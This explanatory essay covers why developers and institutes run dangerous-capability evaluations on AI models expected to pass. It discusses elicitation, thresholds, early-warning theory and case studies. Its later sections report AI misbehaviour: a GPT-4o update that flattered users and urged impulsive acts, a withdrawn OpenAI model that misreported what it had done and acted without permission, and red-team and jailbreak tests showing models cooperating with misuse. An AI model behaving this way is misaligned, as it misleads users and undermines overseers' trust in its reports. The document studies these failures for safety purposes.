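# The value of routinely testing AI models believed to be safe

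## What does it mean to test a model that is expected to pass?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. AI companies run them on new models, usually before release, and a few government institutes and independent organisations run their own. Sometimes nobody knows beforehand how a model will do, but often almost everyone expects it to pass because it is a cheaper version of a model already tested, or a modest update to one. Routine evaluation means testing such models anyway, on a schedule or at every release.

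Anthropic faced this choice in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the new model was below that threshold and that the company tested it anyway. Anthropic explained that its researchers still had a lot to learn about how and how often to evaluate models, and that regular testing would let them improve their methods before more capable models arrived. It had also promised several governments that it would do targeted testing before any major release. Staff tested the model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking and on autonomous work. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute,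 or AISI) tested a near-final version, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, made an initial assessment of how well the model could act on its own.

The model passed, but it also solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic used a similar coding test to judge dangerous autonomy. The model was a minor step by the compute measure but clearly a larger one in coding. When Anthropic upgraded the model that October, the US and UK institutes tested it jointly before release and METR made its own assessment, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

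### From task to score to decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Testers can't check those abilities directly, because that would mean letting a model help build a weapon. They use substitute tasks instead, and someone must then judge what the scores imply.

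One example is a test of Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model from June 2026. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

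The task was a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts average 0.221 on it, and Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat any score at or above that as notable. Staff ran the questions on several snapshots of the model saved during training, and on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal can look like ignorance. They reported the highest score, 0.45, which is about twice the expert average but below the 0.47, 0.50 and 0.56 that three stronger Claude models had already scored. From this and other biology tests, Anthropic concluded that the model warranted CB-1 protections, including filters that block dangerous requests in real time, and released it with them. On CB-2, Anthropic judged Sonnet 5 comparable to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and repeated its conclusion about that model.

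Whether a model is "expected to pass" depends on the threshold. Strictly, a sub-threshold model is one that people believe is below every capability threshold that applies to it. Sonnet 5 doesn't qualify, since Anthropic already treated it as past CB-1, but everyone expected it to stay under the higher thresholds.

### What a low score proves

A high score is fairly easy to interpret, provided the model didn't cheat or see the answers in training. A low score could mean the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, let it try many times and keep the best answer, or build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it act over many steps.

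AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Anthropic's 2024 trigger for full testing was a fourfold increase. If those figures carry over to dangerous abilities, a clever user with good tools could improve a model more than the extra training that would have required Anthropic to test it again.

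Much of the recent evidence concerns how long testers let a model work, which they usually limit by capping the number of tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that scores rose when those caps were raised. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with 80% probability. On hacking tasks, one recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI also runs a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model tested.

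If the score is still rising when the token budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, the testers have better grounds for calling it a ceiling, at least for that setup. On a set of health questions, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. When scores are still rising, underestimating the model can matter for safety decisions. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to match the elicitation that potential misusers could manage.

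More ordinary problems also lower scores. Sonnet 5 scored 0.79 on one long virology task, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable. Rate limits on outside databases had made some subtasks impossible, and the model had also skipped small steps that earn marks. Anthropic sensibly drew no conclusion from the 0.01 shortfall.

Testers can make a low score more informative in two ways. One is to use a rule-out evaluation, a test that is generally easier than the dangerous task and chosen so that failing it shows the model lacks something the task requires. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 such a test, designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, and described it as an indicator that is "necessary but not sufficient". A model that fails it is unlikely to be able to design a new pathogen, but passing doesn't show that a model can. The other is to set an alert threshold, a score below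 the capability threshold that gives testers warning before a model reaches it. If the margin between the two thresholds is wide enough, testers can tolerate imperfect elicitation, though they still have to know roughly how imperfect it is.

### Which models people believe to be safe

The model most commonly expected to pass is a smaller version of one already tested. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Flash, it relied on its tests of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of the company's critical levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that the smaller model is less capable, so the larger one's results cover it. The company's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) makes the same argument for a still smaller model. That model scored 54% on a test of command-line work, up from its predecessor's 31%. For safety, however, the company compared it with the larger Gemini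 3.1 Pro and found no material gain in the areas its safety framework covers.

Minor updates get similar treatment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its conclusion on full tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash and on assessments that found no meaningful new abilities in the update.

Older models seem the safest, since people have been using them for longer. Evaluators test them again mainly to compare new models with them. For instance, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes models from as early as 2019.

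With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, the belief is only that a closed model could already do the same things some months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The US government's counterpart, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. But being behind does little to guarantee that an open-weight model is safe, because the closed models came with monitoring and filters, and their owners could withdraw them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards.

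Another case is a model partway through training. It is usually weaker than the finished model, and the public never uses it, but it can still do harm if someone steals it or if staff use it inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes this argument. It calls testing before release necessary but insufficient and asks developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

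In all these cases the belief rests on some mixture of size, training compute, similarity to a tested model and scores on general benchmarks. European rules use the last two, allowing a developer to skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code of practice. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether a model is "similarly safe" depends on comparable benchmark results and on how alike the models are. Anthropic combines many tests into one capability index, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 169.12.

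These all summarize a model's general ability, but a threshold concerns a particular one. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, in October. Because the model was not at the frontier, the company ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks and left out those that need human experts and participants. Haiku 5.5 scored below the larger models overall, but it beat both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It then struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the result didn't change the verdict, but nobody could have predicted that result from the model's size. Anthropic also notes that a less capable model can still cause harm by acting in ways its developer never intended, and capability rankings do little to show whether a model will do so.

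### Gate and measurement

People run these tests for two different purposes. One is to decide whether a particular model may be released, or with what safeguards. The other is to record how the model performs. Anthropic had both purposes when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. To inform the release decision, it set alert thresholds and planned to convene a council of staff and outside experts if the model exceeded them. It also wanted to refine its methods for later models, and the testing was useful for that even if the council never met.

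A test used as a gate is worth roughly *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that a model has crossed a threshold unnoticed, *d* is the chance that the test would catch it, and *L* is the loss that catching it would avert. For a model that everyone expects to pass, *p* is small, so the product is small unless *L* is enormous, as it may be with biological weapons. Weak elicitation lowers *d* as well. A test used as a measurement is useful even if the result surprises nobody, because the result joins the baseline series (the results of earlier models on the same or linked tests) and helps testers judge the next model.

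Much of the testing done outside the companies can only measure models, not stop their release. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the UK institute (AISI) was not a regulator and meant its results as early warnings, not as verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe". METR publishes a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind, but it skips some releases for lack of capacity. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* said that AISI could not test every released model and chose among them by estimated risk. That leaves much of the testing of supposedly safe models to the developers, who also decide on release. GLM-5.2 was already out when AISI tested it, but the result gave defenders an idea of how many months they had to prepare. AISI could also report that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023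 to over 40% two years later.

A test can also remain useful for comparing models after it can no longer show that they are below a threshold. Anthropic's automated tasks in AI research once helped show that models were below its threshold for automated research. Recent leading models have exceeded the highest marks on all but one of these tasks, so the suite no longer settles that question. Anthropic still ran Sonnet 5 on the tasks that remained useful for comparing it with other models.

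The two purposes call for different test designs. For a gate, testers should try every trick that a determined misuser might. For a measurement, they need to hold conditions steady, or they can't tell a better model from a better scaffold. AISI addressed this in its open-weight study by first running the 70 of its 96 hacking tasks that allowed comparison with past results, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then ran all 96 with 50 million tokens and found that each open model still matched the same closed ones.

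Much of the dispute over testing models believed to be safe comes from judging a test only as a gate when it is also a measurement. Critics who call a test wasted because everybody knew the model would pass are largely right about its value as a gate, but their objection doesn't address its value as a measurement. Defenders still have to show that the tasks will stay comparable and that somebody will later use the result to judge another model, because the measurement is worth making only if both are true.

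## What is the case for testing models believed to be safe?

The case rests on four claimed benefits. Each depends on its own premise, so someone could accept one and reject the rest.

The simplest reason to test a model believed to be safe is that the belief may be wrong. It usually rests on general signs, and a direct test of the dangerous ability might contradict them. Testing helps only if the test can catch what those signs missed and the developer is willing to act on the result. Old findings are an especially weak basis for the belief. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that do scientific work, notes that almost every test result in one part of its survey describes a model that developers have since replaced. It recommends checking each new model before concluding that a task is still beyond AI.

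Testing a model may be worthwhile even if it is safe, because results from successive models form a trend line. Testers can use it to estimate how far the next model will be from a threshold, if the tests stay comparable and abilities grow steadily enough to extrapolate.

The trend line also helps testers spot a jump, meaning a result outside the range that past results predict. This works even if growth isn't smooth, as long as testers have enough past results to tell a jump from ordinary variation.

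Finally, regular testing keeps testers in practice, so their software works and they know how to draw out a model's abilities when the result matters. This assumes that practice on harmless models carries over to dangerous ones, but it might instead teach testers to expect to find nothing dangerous.

### What one test is worth

Whether to test a particular model is a question about the value of information: how much better a decision can someone expect to make with the result than without it? For this model alone, testing pays if

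*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *A*

The left side is the value of the test as a gate, which is the chance that the model is dangerous times the chance that the test catches the danger times the harm avoided. On the right, *C* is the cost of the test, *f* is the chance of a false alarm about a safe model, and *A* is the loss from a false alarm, such as a delayed release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, a test would catch the danger half the time, and catching it would avoid $1 billion of harm. The expected benefit of testing is 0.001 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $500,000. If the test costs $300,000 and has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm that costs $20 million, the expected cost is $300,000 plus about $400,000, or about $700,000. Testing would then lose about $200,000 on average.

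But a small change in the assumptions would reverse that answer. Testing would be worth its cost if the chance of danger were 1 in 700 instead of 1 in 1,000, and nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely. If $10 billion of harm were at stake, testing would be worth its cost even if the chance of danger were 1 in 7,000.

The chance that a test will catch the danger is just as uncertain. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hacking test on which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A developer who ran only the original test would have been falsely reassured.

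The value of a test also depends on why people believe the model is safe. If they believe it because the model did badly on similar tests, and those tests missed an ability, a new test may miss it for the same reason. If they believe it only because the model is small, a direct test is more likely to reveal a mistake.

False alarms are likely when a test is much easier than the dangerous task. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a non-expert make a bioweapon.

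Testers can improve the balance of costs and benefits by starting with a cheap test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to European regulators, who by law must not impose burdens that clearly outweigh their benefits. Its example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Testers could begin with HonestCyberEval, which is a rule-out evaluation because it shows the model the lines of code that contain a planted flaw. If the model succeeds with that help, testers can move on to BountyBench or CyberGym, which are more realistic and more expensive.

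In the invented example, suppose a $20,000 screening test clears 90% of safe models, and the rest go on to the full test. The average testing cost falls from $300,000 to about $50,000. Even if false alarms still cost $400,000, the total is $450,000, less than the $500,000 benefit. The screening test may clear some dangerous models that the full test would have caught, but testing still pays as long as it clears fewer than a tenth of them.

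A cheap screening test may be a poor way to track trends, though. Mougan and colleagues want tests to be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. If every model in a series scores close to zero, the scores provide little information about how fast models are approaching a threshold.

Now suppose that the result will also inform a decision about the next model, which is a bigger step and has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Having the earlier result for comparison raises the chance of catching the danger from 50% to 55%. That improvement is worth 0.02 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $1 million, which more than covers the $200,000 that the full test lost on the first model alone. An improvement of one percentage point would break even.

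A baseline could also help testers recognise false alarms. If it cut the probability of a false alarm on the next model from 2% to 1%, that would save nearly another $200,000.

The case for testing a model that is very probably safe can therefore depend almost entirely on how useful the result is for judging other models. The weak point is the assumed improvement of five percentage points, which would have to be based on evidence about how well past results help testers judge new models. The improvement would also shrink as the series grew, because a twentieth result from a closely related model adds less information than a second one.

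### A mathematical model of early warning

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) works out what testers can expect to detect as AI systems become more dangerous. It places danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples. Each AI system has a true level of danger, *T*, that nobody can observe directly. Testers have tests for different levels and estimate *T* as the highest level at which a test detects danger.

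Test quality can vary along the scale. Test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach level *y*, setting aside any tests for higher levels. It is a rate per unit of danger, so it can be greater than 1.

For the estimate to come out at *y* or lower, testers must miss everything between *y* and the true level. Across a thin slice of the scale with width d*u*, the chance of a miss is 1 − *r*(*u*) d*u*. Multiplying the chances for all the slices gives the probability that the estimate is no higher than *y*:

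*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *T*

If sensitivity is a constant *k*, this becomes exp(−*k*(*T* − *y*)). The average underestimate then approaches 1/*k* as danger rises, so doubling the sensitivity halves the error.

In the paper's main illustration, danger rises by 1 per time step and the threshold is 5. With strong tests (sensitivity of about 2), testers detect that danger has crossed the threshold 0.5 steps late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive (about 0.5), they detect it 1.5 steps late on average. Even with the weak tests, the chance that testers still haven't detected the crossing when danger reaches 10 is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

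The results change if evaluators lack the resources to build tests for the higher levels. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The weak testers now have one level of moderate coverage past the threshold and four levels of very thin coverage. Their chance of missing the crossing is exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), which is exp(−0.9), or about 40%, compared with about 9% for the strong testers. When the weak testers do detect the crossing, they are 1.27 steps late on average. That is less than 1.5, but the average excludes the crossings they miss.

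Comparing the two cases suggests that gaps in coverage can be as harmful as weak tests. Weak tests at every level miss the crossing about as rarely as strong tests that stop just above the threshold, although the weak tests take longer to detect it.

Bova and colleagues also reverse the arrangement, keeping sensitivity at 0.1 up to level 6 and using the better tests only above it. Testers then badly underestimate the danger for most of its rise. The paper's formula gives an average estimate of about 1 for a system that has just reached the threshold at 5. Once danger passes level 6, only strong tests correct the error quickly. The average delay in detecting that a system has crossed the threshold grows by about one step.

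This reversed case matters most for models believed to be safe. The paper acknowledges that good tests placed immediately above the threshold would detect the crossing without the extra delay. But testers still need the lower levels for advance warning, because governments and companies take time to prepare safeguards. If they see no sign of an approaching threshold, they may also cut spending on tests or encourage faster development. The paper recommends splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe levels. It also warns that testers who start late have to build the same tests in less time, with less information about how fast danger is rising.

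A good early record can also mislead. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back under competitive pressure. The estimates are accurate for a while, and then a large error appears just past the threshold. Anyone who saw only the early results would have had good reason to trust the system.

All this depends on strong assumptions. The formula places danger on a single scale, but real danger doesn't lie on one, and the worst harms may require several abilities together. The formula also assumes that tests never give false positives. A test for more danger than a system possesses always comes back negative, so the estimate can only be too low. Errors in that direction are at least the more likely kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about real evaluations, where the worst behaviour that testers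 find is only a lower bound on what a model could do. But false alarms are one of the main drawbacks of testing, and the formula leaves them out.

Bova and colleagues considered applying their theory to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, but found it too difficult to infer how sensitive the tests were. They also say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The delays of 0.5 and 1.5 steps are therefore illustrations and can't be read as months or model generations. The theory is useful for showing where gaps in testing do the most damage, but it can't show whether filling them is worth the money.

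### Will the warning come in time?

The formula assumes that models pass through lower levels of danger that testers can observe. In practice, developers look for precursor capabilities, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which a model without the precursor can't perform the dangerous action.

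Google DeepMind bases its "early warning evaluations" on this idea. The company sets alert thresholds to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment, and says it may test more often if progress makes this safety buffer too small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for not explaining what the buffer is or what determines how often it tests.

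The main objection comes from *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that early warning works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability and the gap between the two is large enough for testers to notice and respond. They think nobody can currently justify either assumption, because researchers don't understand well enough how abilities arise in AI models.

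In their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the warning can fail. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, so a model gains both abilities before anyone tests it again. Or there may be no gap, for instance because a third factor produces both abilities at once. A better scaffold could do this without any new training.

More frequent testing helps if a precursor ability appears only shortly before the dangerous one. It gives no advance warning if the two appear together, although testers might still catch the danger in the new model before release. That may be soon enough to prevent misuse, since the developer can hold the model back. It may be too late if the risk is that the model will act against its developer's wishes, because training the model and using it inside the company could already be dangerous. Early warning is most valuable for that risk, but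 testers also have the least reason to trust its precursors.

There is some evidence that precursors can predict new abilities under controlled conditions. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) combined a signal from inside a neural network with a measure of its behaviour to predict when an ability would appear during training. The ability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training step at which the combined signal appeared, so a signal at step 10,000 would predict the ability between steps 11,100 and 13,600. Either signal alone produced false alarms in some conditions, and the paper says it hasn't established whether the method works for frontier models. Because the gap is short, someone who tested only the finished model would probably find both the precursor and the ability already there.

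### The Firefox test

Recent results in hacking allow a more realistic check. Finding software flaws is a natural precursor to exploiting them, because an attacker must usually find a flaw before writing an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw).

According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says it found a heap of Firefox security flaws*, Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, could find and exploit software flaws. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for these flaws. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better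 at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but warned that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

Axios covered the findings on March 6 in *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). On April 7, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic's next model had produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the Firefox experiment. They hadn't explicitly trained the model to do this, and they attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

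The precursor did appear first, which counts against the more pessimistic version of the objection. But the warning was short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after releasing Opus 4.6, and only one month after the warning was published. Even a month overstates the warning, because Anthropic's researchers had already spent about a month testing Mythos Preview before the announcement, so they must have begun at around the time the warning appeared. And no one could have worked out from two successes that the next model would have 181.

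Anthropic's routine tests were more useful for measuring the size of the change. The company regularly runs its models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step is complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the mid-range Sonnet 4.6 had each reached the third step once in about 7,000 runs. Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten targets. Because the two earlier models had scored almost the same, Carlini and colleagues could be confident that the difference was more than random variation. They would have recognised Mythos Preview as dangerous without this baseline, because working exploits are alarming in themselves, but the baseline let them see how abruptly the ability had arrived.

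Whether testers see a precursor also depends on how they score the test. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A pass-or-fail score would have gone from zero to 30% in one model generation. Progress looks far less sudden when testers count steps, because Opus 4.6 already completed 16 on average, or half of the attack, and Mythos Preview completed 22, or a little over two-thirds.

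A test called ExploitBench gives similar partial credit for exploits by dividing the work into 16 abilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only models since Opus 4.6 had made any progress on the next stage of an attack. That would have been a useful sign in February, but ExploitBench appeared only after Mythos Preview, and no public exploit test available at that model's launch was hard enough to measure what it could do. This resembles the case in which a test loses sensitivity just above the threshold.

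Hacking tests are well suited to giving early warning because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked and testers can repeat the attempt hundreds of times. Tests for biological weapons capability may not reveal early signs of danger as clearly.

### How much warning is enough?

The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that testers don't need perfect warning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes only "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Surprises are tolerable if they don't take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step, are rare enough for developers to handle with reasonable resources, and are confined to narrow abilities. A model that suddenly excels at one part of a dangerous project will probably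 still fail at another.

If those conditions hold, developers can extrapolate from current trends and prepare safeguards before they need them. The paper reviews past research on AI progress and finds that large jumps in general ability are rare, especially when researchers measure at closely spaced points. This supports testing minor models, because doing so adds measurements between major models.

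Mythos Preview fits this picture only partly. Its progress on the institute's simulated attack was moderate, but its improvement on the Firefox test was enormous, and a model that can write exploits can do serious damage even if it has few other abilities. Progress is also continuous relative to the resources that go into AI, not relative to time. If AI systems speed up AI research, a smooth trend could still carry a model past a threshold in weeks. Testers might then have to schedule tests by how much development has taken place since the last one.

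*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) offers another reply to Barnett and Thiergart, proposing that decision-makers allow for error by treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but decision-makers would still have to choose how wide to make the margins, and Barnett and Thiergart say that no one can know how far a model's real abilities extend beyond those it has demonstrated.

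Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could gain some confidence by building a good record of predictions, though they saw no such record in 2024 and worried that too few model generations might remain to establish one. Routinely testing models believed to be safe is the obvious way to build it. Testers could predict each result in advance and use their errors to set safety margins, while mistakes still do little harm.

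The two critics think that developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, and that doing so improves elicitation and gives policymakers shared facts to discuss. But they object to treating a low score as proof that a model is safe, or that the next one will be. Someone who fully accepts that objection can still want routine tests for the trend line, baseline and practice they provide.

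A warning also has to lead to action. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing, because people under a tight deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests that developers guard against this by setting intermediate levels in advance, below the main threshold. If a model reached one, the developer would have to escalate its precautions or explain why it hadn't.

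## How often is the belief that a model is safe wrong?

Nobody has measured how often the belief that a model is safe is wrong, but the known cases involve two kinds of error. People can underestimate what a model can do, for instance when a modest update makes it much better at writing exploits. They can also judge its abilities correctly but miss a change in its behavior, such as a new tendency to flatter users or act without permission.

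Routine capability testing can catch an underestimate of a model's abilities, but it will usually miss a change in behaviour, because a model can score the same on a hacking test before and after it becomes less honest.

### The flattering update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of its GPT-4o model. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

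OpenAI had tested the update before launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company normally tests a new version's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It also runs safety tests, which at the time dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It then gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. The update's test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it.

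Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the model on the strength of its good metrics, despite a few testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

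OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused problems together. During training, an automated process scores a model's answers and makes the kinds that score well more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

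The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

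Tests for hacking or weapons skills would not have caught this error. A larger user trial might not have either, since users' approval was part of the problem. OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test run on both this version and the previous one, which would have let staff compare the two.

### GPT-4.1 and the frontier

Ten days before that update, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, a spokesperson told TechCrunch, "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025). Two months earlier, OpenAI had published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which includes tests of how often that model produced forbidden content and how often it refused harmless requests.

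GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4o at some things. In a comparison OpenAI published at launch, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. But OpenAI's safety rules applied to releases with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", and building better websites isn't evidence that a model can help build weapons.

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes one of the tests that outside researchers then ran. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules, using the instructions it had written for GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated conversations, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

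Some of that difference came from the instructions. When SplxAI's researchers wrote new instructions from scratch, following OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, they got better results, but the work took four to five hours. Adding the same advice to the old instructions didn't help and sometimes made things worse. The test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 was less safe in itself, but better evidence that a business could lose protection by switching to it. Many businesses were likely to switch because OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor.

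According to *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, a team led by the AI researcher Owain Evans found that, after further training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave problematic answers more often than GPT-4o, including on unrelated subjects such as gender roles. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese Qwen family, asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and found that all four became less aligned.

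Other results were mixed. In May, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, lower than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. That summer, Anthropic tested several OpenAI models and found that GPT-4.1 would cooperate with misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. The older GPT-4o did too, so this danger was not new.

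None of these researchers reported a dangerous ability in GPT-4.1 that OpenAI had overlooked. As far as this evidence goes, OpenAI was right that the model's abilities were not at the frontier. But the problems that outsiders found were in how the model followed instructions and how it changed with further training. A routine capability test would probably have confirmed OpenAI's belief and missed these problems.

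OpenAI caught a similar problem before release in 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped an update planned for October. The model was less lazy than before, but it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A model that tries harder to finish a task may also be more willing to act without permission, so the same change could raise its capability scores and make it less safe.

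### Open-weight models

The best evidence of underestimated ability comes from open-weight models, which outsiders can test even if the developer has published no tests. Some developers have published very little. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found no safety tests in the model card for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it gave no results for hacking, resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent, or safeguards.

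The US government's testing centre, CAISI, then ran all three kinds of test. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step without an obviously malicious purpose. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried took over the model when it worked as an agent.

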